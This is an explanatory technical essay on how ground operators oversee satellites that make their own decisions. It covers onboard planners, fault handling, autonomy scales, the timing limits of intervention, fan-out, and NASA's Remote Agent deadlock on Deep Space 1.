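# Transparency and human supervision of satellites that make their own decisions

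## How satellites are run from the ground and which decisions move on board

People on the ground operate uncrewed Earth satellites by radio. These operators plan a satellite's activities, monitor its condition and send it commands. They communicate with it through ground stations, whose antennas can exchange data with a satellite in low orbit only while it is above their horizon. This period, called a pass, lasts minutes, and operators usually have no contact with the satellite between passes.

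Operators traditionally handle the gaps between contacts by listing in advance everything the satellite should do until the next one. Increasingly, software on the satellite makes some of these decisions, such as which pictures to keep, how to respond to a fault and when to fire a thruster. Onboard autonomy is the satellite's authority and ability to choose its own actions instead of executing commands timed from the ground. With it, operators have to find out what the satellite chose, and sometimes why, which they used to know from their own list.

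### One day of a conventional satellite

Planning starts well before the day of operations for Earth-observation satellites such as the European Space Agency's (ESA) Sentinels and the Landsat series, which the US Geological Survey (USGS) operates. ESA's *Flight Operations Segment (FOS)* describes a long-term plan for Sentinel-1 that covers a complete orbit cycle and repeats indefinitely, with short-term updates nominally every two weeks. According to USGS's *Landsat Mission Control*, the Landsat team turns its plans into sets of instructions and uploads new ones about twice a week.

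*Centralized mission planning and scheduling system for the Landsat Data Continuity Mission* (2014), on the mission also known as Landsat 8, lists the constraints a plan must meet: gaps between contacts, limited onboard memory, limited downlink capacity and antennas that several users share. The plan can include an image of a stretch of coast only if the memory has room for it and the satellite can download the data during a later contact.

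The result is a command sequence, a list of timed instructions that the satellite executes as written. To photograph the coast, the satellite might turn to a specified attitude at 10:36, switch on the camera at 10:40, record 20 frames from 10:42, turn its solar panels back to the Sun, point at the ground station at 11:15, and send the data.

People check such a list before sending it to the satellite. *Shifting Satellite Control Paradigms* (Poole, Bettinger and Reith, 2021) describes the routine for an orbit manoeuvre. One team member scripts the commands, several others review the script, and an operator sends it at the next scheduled opportunity. This is human-in-the-loop control, in which a person must approve an action before it happens. The paper attributes the practice to limited onboard computing power and to proprietary designs that differed from satellite to satellite.

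A station in Kiruna, Sweden, sends commands to the imaging satellite Sentinel-2 and receives critical data on its health. The satellite sends its images on another radio band to stations in Italy, Spain and Svalbard, according to ESA's *Data flow*. ESA's *Sentinel-2 operations* describes the same split in the ground organisation, with one half responsible for flight control and the other for downloading and processing images. The people who monitor the satellite therefore do not necessarily look at its images.

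On board, a scheduler stores commands and releases each one when the satellite's clock reaches its set time. *Space segment operability* (2025) contains rules for tracking commands, which missions adapt to their own needs. It is published by the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), a joint effort of ESA, national agencies and industry associations. Under these rules, the ground must be able to verify the acceptance, routing and execution of every command. Every command packet must also carry its source, and a command from the stored schedule counts as coming from the ground. An operator reading the records can therefore distinguish what people ordered from what on-board software ordered.

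The last step of the day is to compare the satellite's data with the prediction. ECSS requires that power consumption and data volume follow deterministically from the satellite's configuration, so operators can work out beforehand how full the battery and memory should be. If the memory holds 10 frames of coast instead of the planned 20, the camera may have started late or some frames may never have reached storage. The comparison is fairly easy because the same team wrote the list and knows what the satellite should have done and what each action was for.

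### Telemetry, fault handling and safe mode

Telemetry is the measurements and event records that the satellite sends to the ground about its own state. ECSS uses the word more broadly and includes images. Most telemetry is housekeeping data, which arrives in a regular cycle. Each channel carries one quantity, such as the battery voltage, the speed of a wheel or the position of a switch. The software writes an event record when the satellite changes mode, a command fails or a value crosses a limit.

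Operators need both channels and event records. A channel gives the voltage at 10:40:00 and again at 10:40:10, so a dip between the two samples goes unrecorded unless the satellite is built to catch it. For quantities that matter to operations, ECSS requires the satellite to store such an event and send the value. An event record shows what the onboard software concluded or did. A report that said only "star tracker failed" would not meet the standard, which requires an anomaly report to identify the anomaly, give its time and include a record of the inputs to the detection function, ranging from a snapshot to a history.

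Many of these reports come from fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR) functions. To detect a fault, the software checks a reading against a limit, an expected value or the largest change allowed between consecutive samples. ECSS does not allow a single sample to trigger a response, because one corrupted reading would then be enough to switch equipment off. Isolation keeps the fault from spreading, for instance by cutting power to the unit. Recovery restores the lost function where possible.

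Fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR) works in layers, starting with the smallest intervention. If a sensor stops responding, for example, the software first repeats its request, then switches to the spare sensor. If the satellite still cannot determine where it is pointing, the problem passes to the level that manages the whole spacecraft. The top layer in the European scheme is ground control.

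Safe mode is the level just below ground control, a minimal state in which the satellite keeps power and communication and waits. The satellite must be able to stay in safe mode for much longer than the ground needs to react, and operators decide when it leaves. Thales Alenia Space's *State of the art and perspectives of autonomy* (2019), a presentation by the satellite manufacturer, describes the simplest design, in which any failure switches off the payload and sends the satellite to safe mode. Recovery is simple and reliable, but the mission stops for hours or days. A more elaborate design with about four layers handles equipment failures by switching to spare units, so the mission can continue. This design costs more to build, and the satellite makes a few decisions that people used to make.

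The European standard requires that operators on the ground be able to switch every FDIR function on and off by command, with exceptions such as fuses. A function they have disabled must stay disabled in normal modes until they enable it again. Operators can also block the automatic entry into safe mode, but they must first get past a protection mechanism, such as a separate unlocking command, because the standard treats this as a last resort.

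### Decisions that can move on board

The operations described so far require little choice by the satellite. Poole and his co-authors call the self-contained execution of repetitive tasks "automation" and reserve "autonomy" for a satellite that can make changes with little or no human involvement. A scheduler that releases a command at 10:40 is an example of automation, while software that drops the 10:40 image because clouds cover the coast, and photographs a volcano instead, is an example of autonomy.

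*Autonomy and Operations* (2018), a set of slides in ESA's conference archive, lists functions that could move on board, including mission planning, fault handling, orbit control, collision avoidance and payload data processing. A mistake would be much more serious in some of these functions than in others.

- **Data selection.** A cloud detector can discard useless images before they take up the downlink. A wrong choice costs a picture, but if the satellite deletes the picture, operators have nothing left against which to check the detector.
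- **Scheduling.** The ground sends goals and priorities, and the satellite works out the times. Mistakes here mostly cost observations, and a later plan can often make up for them.
- **Fault response.** The satellite goes beyond safe mode and repairs or works around the fault. A wrong diagnosis may switch off healthy equipment.
- **Attitude control.** The continuous small corrections that keep a satellite pointing have to happen on board anyway, since they cannot wait for a pass. What can change is who chooses the direction, and what sort of software computes the corrections.
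- **Orbit manoeuvres.** These use up propellant, which no later command can restore, and they change the satellite's path relative to everything else in orbit.

The number of satellites in a large constellation is a reason to move decisions on board. Poole and his co-authors expect each of their satellites to detect and correct its own deviations in attitude and position, because the ground stations could not handle so many contacts. Operators are then on call instead of doing continuous hands-on work.

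Orbit manoeuvres also show a limit to how far decisions can move on board. ESA and Airbus France studied how much autonomy satellites could have while they raise their orbits with electric thrusters, which is a long and repetitive process. The study found that operators on the ground must always know a satellite's position, planned actions and performance, however autonomous it is. They must also monitor it at a minimum frequency to avoid collisions, and the satellite may well have less information than they do about the debris around it.

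The software that makes a satellite's decisions can be one of three kinds, and what operators can inspect differs greatly among them.

A **fixed rule** is an instruction such as "if the battery voltage stays below 26 volts for three samples in a row, switch off the camera". Engineers write it before launch, operators can read it, and anyone who has the three samples can predict what it will do. Most fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR) uses fixed rules.

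An **onboard planner** is software that turns goals and priorities into a schedule of activities and revises it as conditions change. In a simple version it looks for the set of activities *S* with the greatest total priority that still fits the resources:

maximise Σ *pᵢ* over all activities *i* in *S*, subject to Σ *mᵢ* ≤ *M*

Here *pᵢ* is the priority of activity *i*, *mᵢ* the memory it needs and *M* the free memory. A real planner has further constraints for power, time and pointing. Suppose image A has priority 5 and needs 6 gigabytes, while B and C have priority 3 and need 3 gigabytes each. With 6 gigabytes free, the planner takes B and C and leaves out A, the most important image, because B and C have a combined priority of 6. With 5 gigabytes free, it can take only B or C. All these numbers are open to inspection, but no single line of the plan explains why A is missing in the first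 case, because the reason depends on B and C together.

A **neural controller** is a trained neural network that maps sensor readings to control actions. It computes *u* = *f*(*x*; *θ*), where *x* might be the satellite's measured attitude and rotation, *u* the torque for each wheel, and *θ* the network's weights, often thousands or more, which are set by training. The calculation is ordinary arithmetic, and with fixed weights the same input gives the same output. But an operator generally cannot point to any weight as "the voltage limit" or "the priority of the coast", so reading the software does not explain an action the way reading a rule does.

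One satellite can combine a network that finds clouds, a planner that schedules other work in the time this frees, and fixed rules that keep either from draining the battery too far.

### Levels of autonomy

Several schemes rate satellites' autonomy on a scale. The most recent is by Baker and Phillips (2025), engineers at the company BlueHalo and the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Their paper, *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels*, proposes six levels, modelled on those for cars and aircraft.

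| Level | What the satellite does | What stays with the ground |
|---|---|---|
| 0, basic controllability | Enters safe mode when an anomaly occurs | All analysis and every other action |
| 1, ground systems assistance | Reports its own assessment of its condition and surroundings | Checking that assessment against other telemetry; all commanding |
| 2, advanced assistance | Forecasts risks and devises remedies | Evaluating the remedies and starting any action |
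| 3, partial automation | Acts on faults and risks without approval; proposes mission plans | Approving the mission plans |
| 4, full automation | Makes and executes mission plans, then reports | Monitoring decisions on a regular schedule |
| 5, autonomous | Sets the parameters of the mission as well; reports on request | Occasional oversight |

A human is in the loop at Level 2, and at Level 3 for mission plans. Level 4 is closest to a human on the loop, where the system acts and a person watches and can veto. The two are not quite the same, because Level 4 is described in terms of monitoring and reports on results, while a veto also needs a working link before the action.

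The companion paper, *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Baker and Phillips, 2025), applies the same six levels to constellations and proposes a parallel set for ground systems. It also describes how messages between the satellite and the ground change with the level. At Level 1, the ground sends a detailed list in time order, much like the one for the coast. At higher levels, the messages concern tasks and goals, and from Level 3 the satellite increasingly decides what is sent over the link.

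The European levels are older and appear in a table in ECSS (2005). In the 2025 edition, the ground controls an E1 satellite in real time, and the satellite has little capability on board. At E2, the satellite executes a stored schedule that the ground has prepared. At E3, events on board can trigger actions and procedures, and at E4 the satellite replans its mission around goals. ECSS defines onboard autonomy as managing operations without the ground for a given period. By that definition, a satellite working through a week of timed commands is autonomous, but if autonomy means choosing actions, satellites have little of it below E3.

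The two scales do not match, because E1 to E4 cover only normal operations and ECSS treats fault handling separately. For example, a satellite that follows a timed list but switches to spare units by itself when equipment fails is at E2 for normal operations. On the American scale, its fault handling looks like Level 3 and its mission planning like Level 0. A single number would hide this difference, which an operator needs to know about.

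Instead of giving a single number, a third scheme rates four tasks separately: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. The satellite with the timed list would score high on carrying out decisions and low on selecting them. *Recommendations to Advance Space Trusted Autonomy*, by Jones, Stafford and colleagues, adopts this taxonomy from Save and Feuerberg (2012). The report comes from a partnership of NASA, the US Department of the Air Force and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites. The partnership rated first deployment, routine operations and abnormal events separately, since the human role may differ between them.

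The same paper defines "space trusted autonomy". "Space" restricts the term to space systems, "trusted" means that operators and stakeholders have confidence in the system's behaviour, and "autonomy" means that the system has some decision-making authority. The paper's most useful distinction is between a *trusted* system, which has met the confidence threshold of whoever assesses it, and a *trustworthy* one, which should meet that threshold. Whether a system is trusted depends on people's judgment, which can be wrong, so operators may rely on an untrustworthy planner or switch off a trustworthy one.

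Baker and Phillips acknowledge the limits of their scale of autonomy levels, which they intend for education, for talking to lawmakers and even for marketing material. They concede that its terms are loose, that it gives designers little help and that it leaves out the complexity of the satellite, its surroundings and its task. They also cite Hobbs and colleagues, who pointed out in 2023 that autonomy levels describe the roles of humans and machines but do not address trust or readiness. Hobbs and colleagues drew up two separate nine-step scales for those. A satellite can therefore be rated Level 4 even if nobody has properly tested its software. The levels also do not separate the three kinds of decision-maker. Baker and Phillips expressly allow for autonomy without artificial intelligence, so a fixed rule and a neural network may share a level.

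### Transparency and supervisability

Transparency and supervisability also matter to the people on the ground, and a satellite's level of autonomy does not determine either. Transparency is how well operators can find out what the satellite did, why it did it and what it will do next. Supervisability is how well they can follow and judge its behaviour, and change or stop it in time.

The European standard defines observability as the availability of information on the satellite's status, configuration and performance, and commandability as the provision of adequate control functions. Both are necessary for transparency and human supervision, but they are narrower concepts. Operators can have full information on a satellite's status without knowing why it made a decision, and a command to disable a function is of little use if it arrives after the function has acted.

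A satellite might calculate and perform its own manoeuvres to avoid debris. Suppose it records the approaching object, the estimated risk, the alternatives it rejected and the reason for the burn it chose, but the record only reaches the ground at the next pass, two hours after the burn. The satellite is transparent, because operators can explain the manoeuvre completely, but it is hardly supervisable, because they had no chance to prevent the burn.

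Suppose a satellite has a relay link that is always open. A neural network on board picks each manoeuvre, and the satellite sends operators the time, direction and size of the burn an hour ahead, but not the reasons for it. If an operator objects, the satellite cancels the burn. Operators can supervise the manoeuvre quite well without knowing why the network chose it, because they can compute the new orbit and check it against their own catalogue of objects before the burn.

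## Why onboard decisions are harder to interpret, supervise and stop

A team that wrote its satellite's command sequence can check the telemetry against it. If the satellite carries an onboard planner, the team has no such sequence, because the planner works out the schedule after the last contact with the ground. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs many of the agency's deep-space missions, spent two years studying how this would affect people on the ground. They published their analysis in Castano, Vaquero and colleagues' *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft* (2022) and Castano, Rossi and colleagues' *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft* (2023).

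Their test case was an imagined tour of Neptune and its moon Triton. Their findings about planners do not depend on distance and apply to Earth satellites as well, but their findings about communication apply only in part.

### One prediction becomes many

According to Castano and colleagues in 2022, a mission that uses a command sequence usually produces just one prediction for each quantity. The sequence either runs as planned or stops early because of a fault, so operators can be fairly confident that all went well if the measurements match the prediction.

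A planner turns the operators' goals into specific activities based on the spacecraft's state and what it senses, as Vaquero, Rossi and colleagues explain in *A Knowledge Engineering Framework for Mission Operations of Increasingly Autonomous Spacecraft* (2022). Operators therefore do not know in advance which activities the satellite will carry out. This is by design, because the planner acts on information that the ground does not have.

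Small differences in the spacecraft's state or surroundings can also lead to drastically different schedules. Castano and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that all of them may be nominal, because each correctly turns the operators' intent into actions. In one of the JPL scenarios, a camera resets while observing Triton. The observation takes longer than planned, so the planner skips some low-priority targets and keeps those the mission will have only one chance to see. In another, power use rises unexpectedly during an engine burn, fault protection interrupts an observation, and the planner moves it later. In both cases the spacecraft behaves correctly, but the ground receives data that nobody had predicted.

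An Earth satellite might skip a picture of the coast because clouds were in the way, an earlier picture took too long, or its memory was nearly full. It might also skip the coast to photograph an erupting volcano instead. But its camera could be failing, and operators can't be sure of that until they have ruled out the other explanations.

Operators can still predict what the satellite will do, but only as a range. The JPL engineers would simulate thousands of runs, with different delays, power draws and discoveries, and compare the telemetry with the runs most like the real one. A match with a range is weaker evidence than a match with a single value. If a healthy satellite on a fixed list should have its battery between 70 and 72 per cent full at 11:15, a reading of 65 per cent means that something is wrong. With a planner, healthy runs might leave the battery anywhere between 55 and 90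 per cent full, and operators would then learn almost nothing from the same reading.

They can recover much of the precision by finding out which activities ran and simulating those again. Every specialist on the ground then depends on a reconstruction of the planner's decisions. For example, a thermal engineer cannot tell whether a warm transmitter is faulty without knowing how long the planner kept it on.

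### A planner can hide a weakening battery

Castano and colleagues also warn that a planner can hide a weak component by planning around it. An example with invented numbers shows how.

A satellite takes pictures while it is in the Earth's shadow, where the battery is its only source of power. During each pass through the shadow, basic functions use 20 watt-hours, and the planner must leave at least 60 watt-hours in reserve. The planner has three picture requests. The coast has priority 5 and takes 8 watt-hours to photograph, a volcano has priority 4 and takes 6, and a city has priority 2 and also takes 6. The planner chooses the combination with the greatest total priority that fits within the available energy. All energies in the table are in watt-hours.

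| Energy at start of shadow | Available for pictures | Planner's choice | Energy at end | Energy at end if a fixed list took all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (new battery) | 20 | Coast, volcano, city | 60 | 60 |
| 95 | 15 | Coast, volcano | 61 | 55 |
| 93 | 13 | Volcano, city | 61 | 53 |

With 95 watt-hours, the planner drops the city, which has the lowest priority. With 93, it can't schedule both the coast and the volcano, which together need 94. It then selects the volcano and the city, with a total priority of 6, over the coast alone, which has the highest individual priority, 5. A difference of 0.1 watt-hours between two nights can therefore change the schedule if the available energy falls below 94 watt-hours on one of them.

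Operators who only check whether the battery stays above its reserve see readings of 60, 61 and 61, which suggest that the battery is in slightly better condition than when it was new. A fixed list would have used some of the reserve as soon as the battery lost any capacity, and a limit check would have reported it. With the planner, no limit check fails until the battery has lost a fifth of its capacity and holds less than 80 watt-hours, which is too little to support even the basic functions without using the reserve.

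A team can still detect the weakness by plotting the energy at the start of each shadow and seeing it fall. Castano and colleagues conclude that operators therefore need to inspect the spacecraft's state closely. Missing pictures are also a clue, but a weak one when requests change from day to day and clouds also cause missing pictures.

In this example, the planner does its job well by protecting the reserve and taking the most valuable pictures it can. The fixed list would use up more of the reserve every night until somebody intervened. Because the planner prevents that drain, operators lose a warning.

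A changing workload also makes it harder to study how a satellite ages. Riquelme (2026), a satellite engineer with the Chilean Air Force, compared telemetry from 2013 and 2025 to find out how the battery of the Earth-observation satellite FASat-Charlie had degraded. Such a comparison is simplest if the satellite does similar work in both years. If a planner reduces the load as the battery ages, the voltage falls less than it otherwise would, and the analyst has to correct for the load before estimating the degradation.

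### How much the satellite can send back

To find out why the coast is missing, operators need the information the planner used to make the schedule: the energy estimate and the requests, with their priorities and requirements. The JPL engineers would like spacecraft to send back the inputs to each autonomous function and a trace of how it processed them. They expect limited bandwidth to prevent much of this on deep-space missions, so people on the ground would have to reconstruct the decisions from incomplete information.

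The following figures are illustrative and describe a satellite with a slow link. If it has 2,500 sensors and records each one once a second with 16 bits, it produces

2,500 × 16 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 gigabits a day.

With one hour of contact a day at 100 kilobits a second, it can return

100,000 × 3,600 = 0.36 gigabits,

or about a tenth. The satellite could send each value every ten seconds, but this would leave almost nothing for event records or for the planner's inputs. It could also send summaries, or store the full record and send the parts that operators ask for, provided they know what to ask for.

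Telemetry can miss brief events that happen between samples. *NEOSSat's Extended Mission* (Lavoie, 2025) describes a Canadian space telescope, in orbit around the Earth since 2013, that measures its battery voltage and current every 14.4 seconds. Equipment such as a reaction wheel, which turns the satellite, can briefly draw a large current between two samples. The surge would not appear in the telemetry, but it could still trigger the circuit that switches equipment off to save power.

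Limited bandwidth is less of an obstacle to supervising most Earth satellites than to supervising a spacecraft at Neptune. Castano and colleagues acknowledge that Earth orbiters can communicate with very little delay and that bandwidth typically does not restrict their engineering data. A planner's inputs can also be small. One snapshot of all 2,500 values takes 40 kilobits, so sending one every ten minutes takes about 6 megabits a day, less than 2 per cent of what even the slow link can carry. A team that plans for these snapshots before launch can probably fit them into the downlink.

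Fifty requests allow 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a million billion, so no satellite can report every schedule it rejected. Operators have to rerun the planner on the ground to see what it would have done under other conditions.

Decisions based on images are harder to check, because the image itself is the input. In the JPL example, a detector looks for plumes on Triton and finds none. There may have been no plume, the detector's threshold may have been too high, or the sensor's gain may have been wrong. Having all the images would help to determine which, but the link cannot carry them all. An Earth satellite that discards cloudy pictures has a similar problem, since sending them all down for checking would defeat the purpose of the cloud detector.

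Communication can also get worse when operators need it most. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026), a roadmap for adaptable deep-space missions, notes that the communication rate drops substantially during anomalies, citing two NASA spacecraft, the Jupiter orbiter Galileo and the test probe Deep Space 1. A fault can cut communication in Earth orbit too. The more severe of the two levels of NEOSSat's protective circuit switches off the onboard computer and the radio transponders.

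### Neural controllers are hard to explain even with complete data

Operators who have all the inputs to a planner's decision can rerun the planner, changing one input at a time. In the example, raising the satellite's energy from 93 to 94 watt-hours returns the coast to the schedule, which shows that the satellite skipped it for lack of energy.

Operators can rerun a neural controller too, as long as they also have any internal memory the network carries from one step to the next. But rerunning it only reproduces the action, and operators want to know the reason for the action.

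A conventional controller for one axis of the satellite might compute the torque of a wheel as

*u* = −*k*₁*e* − *k*₂*r*

where *e* is the pointing error, *r* the rate of rotation, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ are fixed numbers. If the torque is unexpectedly large, an operator can calculate how much of it comes from the error and how much from the rotation. The two numbers have the same meaning at every moment.

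A small neural controller with six inputs, two layers of 64 units and three outputs has 4,803 adjustable numbers, and the effect of each depends on many others. Engineers can measure how strongly each input affects the torque in a given state, but the result generally holds only close to that state. In a different attitude, other units may become active, and the same input may matter much more or not at all.

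The designers of a neural controller specify what they want during training, through examples or a score that the network learns to maximise. If the network turns the satellite in an odd direction, the turn may be a sensible response to an unusual state, or training may never have covered that state. Operators cannot easily tell which, even if they know every input. Engineers can check a fixed rule by testing it just above and just below its limit. Testing helps less with a network, which has no list of limits to check.

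Castano and colleagues describe a related trade-off for planning software that relies on rules of thumb only loosely connected to the goals. Operators on the ground can run the exact flight software as a black box, which reproduces the spacecraft's behaviour more faithfully but is much harder to interpret. Operators of a neural controller face much the same trade-off.

Operators have less need to know why a controller made a decision when they can check the result in another way. If the controller only has to keep the satellite pointed at a target, the pointing error shows whether it succeeded, and operators may not need an explanation. They need one when it is unclear what the right result is, or when they have to predict how the controller will behave in a state it has not encountered.

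### When an intervention comes in time

Operators can prevent harm only if they act before it happens:

*t*(wait) + *t*(notice) + *t*(diagnose) + *t*(command) < *t*(harm)

Operators must wait for a pass over a ground station to receive the satellite's data. Someone then has to notice the problem, find its cause, write and review commands, and get them to the satellite, which may take another pass. The time available before a fault causes harm runs from the start of the fault, so it includes the wait for data.

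Suppose the battery in the earlier example loses one watt-hour every ten days. After 200 days, it can no longer power the satellite through the shadow without using its reserve. With a fixed list, the battery fails a limit check within ten days. If operators then wait half a day for a pass, take two weeks to diagnose the fault and two days to send new commands, they finish less than 27 days after the fault begins.

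With the planner, no limit check fails before day 200. Somebody would notice when the satellite stopped taking pictures altogether, after about 140 days, and the same diagnosis and commands would be complete on about day 157. The condition still holds, but the margin falls from more than 170 days to just over 40. Operators would regain most of the margin if they plotted the energy at the start of the shadow every month.

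Suppose a thruster valve sticks open and the satellite loses a dangerous amount of propellant within 20 minutes. If the next pass is 90 minutes away, operators can't respond in time, however quickly they diagnose the fault. With a permanent relay link, they might notice the problem in 2 minutes, diagnose it in 10 and send a command in 5, which leaves 3 minutes to spare. But if the satellite may start burns on its own, they must first check that this burn is not deliberate. If that takes 5 minutes, the total rises to 22 minutes and the command arrives too late. Operators may also take longer than planned to notice the problem, because people become less vigilant when they supervise a system that rarely fails.

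Fast faults therefore require onboard protection, but that protection also has limits. In its guidance on a requirement for crewed spacecraft, NASA's *Software Engineering Handbook* acknowledges that a system cannot detect or isolate every catastrophic fault in time.

The command must also have the effect operators want. ECSS provides for "essential" commands, which reach their destination without involving the onboard software, so operators can still act if that software fails. However, operators cannot change some onboard reactions. On NEOSSat, electronic components set the voltages at which a protective circuit acts, and nobody can change those voltages in flight. As the battery aged and the circuit began to react when it should not, the team had to change how it operated the satellite.

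Cancelling one of a planner's activities can change others. If operators forbid the picture of the volcano when the battery holds 93 watt-hours, the planner photographs the coast instead and drops the city, because photographing both would take 14 watt-hours and only 13 are available. Castano and colleagues warn of such effects and want operators to retest the rest of the plan after each change.

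A complete stop is not always safe either. Castano and colleagues contrast a Mars lander, which typically stops and waits for the ground when something goes wrong, with a spacecraft flying past a moon, which cannot stop. A satellite in Earth orbit can stop its other activities by entering safe mode, but it keeps moving along the same orbit. If operators put it into safe mode just before a manoeuvre to avoid another object, they may leave it on a collision course.

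### How many satellites one operator can supervise

In a constellation, the time operators spend on one satellite is time they cannot spend on the others. Robotics researchers estimate how many machines one person can handle with a measure called fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from neglect time, which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the person then has to spend on it. Each robot takes up a fraction of the person's time equal to interaction time divided by the sum of the two. Fan-out is the inverse of this fraction:

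fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose each satellite can run for 50 minutes without attention and then needs 5 minutes of diagnosis by an operator. One operator can look after 50/5 + 1 = 11 satellites. If the satellites' decisions are harder to understand and diagnosis takes 10 minutes, the number falls to 50/10 + 1 = 6. To get back to 11, each satellite would have to run for 100 minutes on its own.

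The 50-minute neglect time is an assumption, and a satellite that handles more by itself should be able to run for longer. If neglect time rises to 200 minutes and diagnosis takes 10, one operator can supervise 21 satellites, up from the original 11. If diagnosis took 5 minutes, the operator could supervise 41. Under this formula, autonomy can still increase the number of satellites per operator, but decisions that are hard to understand reduce the gain.

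A planner that accepts simple goals may save an operator little time if the operator then has to work to understand its decisions. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), divide interaction time into choosing the robot that needs attention, recalling its situation, solving its problem and giving the command. In their experience with several robots, giving the command takes only a minor part of that time.

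The formula tends to overestimate how many robots one person can supervise. Olsen and Goodrich expect interaction to take more effort as the number of robots grows, because people have to keep more situations in mind. When Olsen and Wood measured in advance how long simulated robots could run alone, they got longer times than in actual use. People intervened early when they saw a robot heading for trouble, and often gave robots shorter tasks because they did not trust them with longer ones.

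*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates the time a robot can manage alone from the time its operator thinks it can. In the study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots a person could handle. The paper's own model predicts that the actual number falls further below the maximum as the operator's estimate diverges from the robot's real ability. This suggests that transparency matters for satellites too, because operators who cannot tell why a satellite discarded a picture have little basis for estimating how long they can leave it alone. But all three papers are about robots, and satellite operators may behave differently.

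Fan-out is also an average, but satellites of the same design can have the same problem at the same time. If all 11 need attention at once, the last one waits 50 minutes when each diagnosis takes 5 minutes, and 100 minutes when it takes 10. This wait must also fit within the time to harm.

### How much of the difficulty comes from autonomy

The JPL engineers also note that autonomy makes a spacecraft's states easier to estimate, because a planner is supposed to keep them within prescribed limits. In the battery example, as long as any pictures still fit, an operator without telemetry can say that the battery ended the shadow with between 60 and 66 watt-hours, whatever its age. With the fixed list, the energy would depend on how far the battery had degraded. The planner therefore helps the operator judge whether the satellite is safe tonight, but it makes the battery's health harder to assess.

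The limits set for an onboard planner protect a satellite only as well as the planner's estimates allow. The internal resistance of NEOSSat's battery has risen to about 2.6 ohms, which Lavoie gives as an increase of 400 per cent. A load of 2 amperes now lowers the voltage by 5.2 volts, even though the battery still has enough capacity for the time in the Earth's shadow, so voltage is no longer a reliable measure of the remaining charge. A planner that estimated its energy from the voltage would get it wrong, and its limits would protect the satellite less well than operators believed.

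Another objection is that conventional satellites also go unobserved between passes. NEOSSat supports this objection, because the system that acted on its own there was a protective circuit, not a planner. The satellite spends about 100 days a year in orbits that pass through the Earth's shadow, and its power supply coped with this until the 2021–22 season. Then the voltage dropped during a contact with the ground, and the circuit switched equipment off. When the team investigated, they found that the voltage in the shadow had been falling further every year. Evidently, a component can weaken unnoticed for years even without an onboard planner.

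A simple circuit can also act in a way that operators cannot explain. Lavoie describes a hypothetical power shortage in which NEOSSat's circuit switches off all non-essential equipment. The current falls by 0.6 amperes, and with a resistance of 2 ohms the voltage rises by 1.2 volts, back above the level at which the circuit withdraws its warning signal. The onboard software would almost certainly miss such a short signal, and operators would find most of the satellite switched off with no direct explanation.

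Autonomy therefore makes faults even harder to detect and explain. The team discovered NEOSSat's weak battery because the satellite carried out a contact at full power and a voltage limit failed. A planner that knew about the weakness might have moved the contact out of the shadow. This would have prevented the shutdown, but the team might have discovered the decline later. A planner also gives operators more legitimate explanations to consider when something looks odd.

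The examples use numbers chosen to make each effect visible, so measurements are needed to show how much worse the problem becomes in practice. The slightest difference can change a real schedule only if the requests use nearly all of the battery or memory, and flight logs would be needed to show how often that happens. Only tests with people can show how long operators need to notice and diagnose a hidden fault, or whether tools that reconstruct a planner's decisions shorten that time. Estimates of the time to harm have to come from each satellite's design and from records of past failures.

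## What operators learned from satellites flown with onboard decision-making

Since 1999, engineers have repeatedly let software choose the actions of a working spacecraft, mostly to find out whether the software worked. During these flights, people on the ground also had to follow a spacecraft whose next command they had not written, and the best-documented flight failed in a way that no alarm was set up to detect.

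### Remote Agent stopped without an alarm

In May 1999, NASA gave control of Deep Space 1, a probe for testing new technology, to a program called Remote Agent. The probe was roughly 100 million kilometres from Earth when a software fault occurred, but the same fault could also occur in Earth orbit.

Remote Agent consisted of an onboard planner, an executive that carried out the planner's schedule, and a diagnosis program that compared sensor readings with a model of the hardware. The ground supplied goals, such as periods of engine thrust and pictures for navigation, and the software worked out the commands. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes the flight. The run began on 17 May and should have lasted two days. The team simulated a camera switch that was stuck on. Remote Agent tried and failed to turn the camera off, then made a new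 plan that allowed for the camera staying on.

The next morning, the team saw that the ion engine was still firing after Remote Agent should have turned it off. The telemetry otherwise indicated that the program was healthy. The engineers noticed the problem because they had rehearsed this scenario and knew roughly when the engine should stop. If the planner had been working on unrehearsed goals, they could have mistaken a long burn for part of its plan.

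By late afternoon they had the cause, a flaw in the way two threads of the executive waited for each other. (Threads are parts of a program that run side by side.) In simplified form, it worked like this:

1. Thread A checks whether thread B has finished its step. It has not, so A prepares to wait for B's signal.
2. Before A starts waiting, B finishes and sends the signal. Nobody is listening yet, so the signal is lost.
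3. A starts waiting for a signal that has already gone.
4. B moves on to a point where it needs a signal from A, and waits too.

Programmers call this a deadlock. Neither thread had crashed, so there was no error to report. The usual remedy is to lock steps 1 and 3 together so that nothing can happen between them, but the programmers had left out that lock in one place. The order of events that triggers the deadlock is rare. Nayak and colleagues report that it had not occurred in thousands of opportunities on the ground computers.

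The team ended the run with a command from the ground. On 21 May, Remote Agent handled three more simulated faults in a shorter scenario: an electronics unit that stopped communicating, a sensor giving false readings and a thruster stuck shut.

The delay did little harm, mainly because Deep Space 1's ion engine was so weak. It produced at most 92 millinewtons, which changes the speed of a probe weighing almost 500 kilograms by less than one metre per second in an hour. The engineers could therefore spend most of a day on the diagnosis. In the same deadlock, a chemical thruster might have emptied the tank before anyone looked at the data.

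A group at NASA's Ames Research Center examined the code afterwards with a model checker, a tool that tries every possible order of events, including rare ones that test runs can miss. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* (Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, 2000) reports that the tool exposed the deadlock. The group had found an error of the same pattern in another part of the executive in 1997, two years before the flight. The fault could therefore be found by analysis of the code, but not by more test runs.

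The case is a warning to operators about "heartbeat" signals, which a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. A deadlocked executive can keep sending them. A more useful check would give every activity a latest finishing time and raise an alarm when one overruns. For this, the planner would have to send its current schedule to the ground or to a separate monitor on board.

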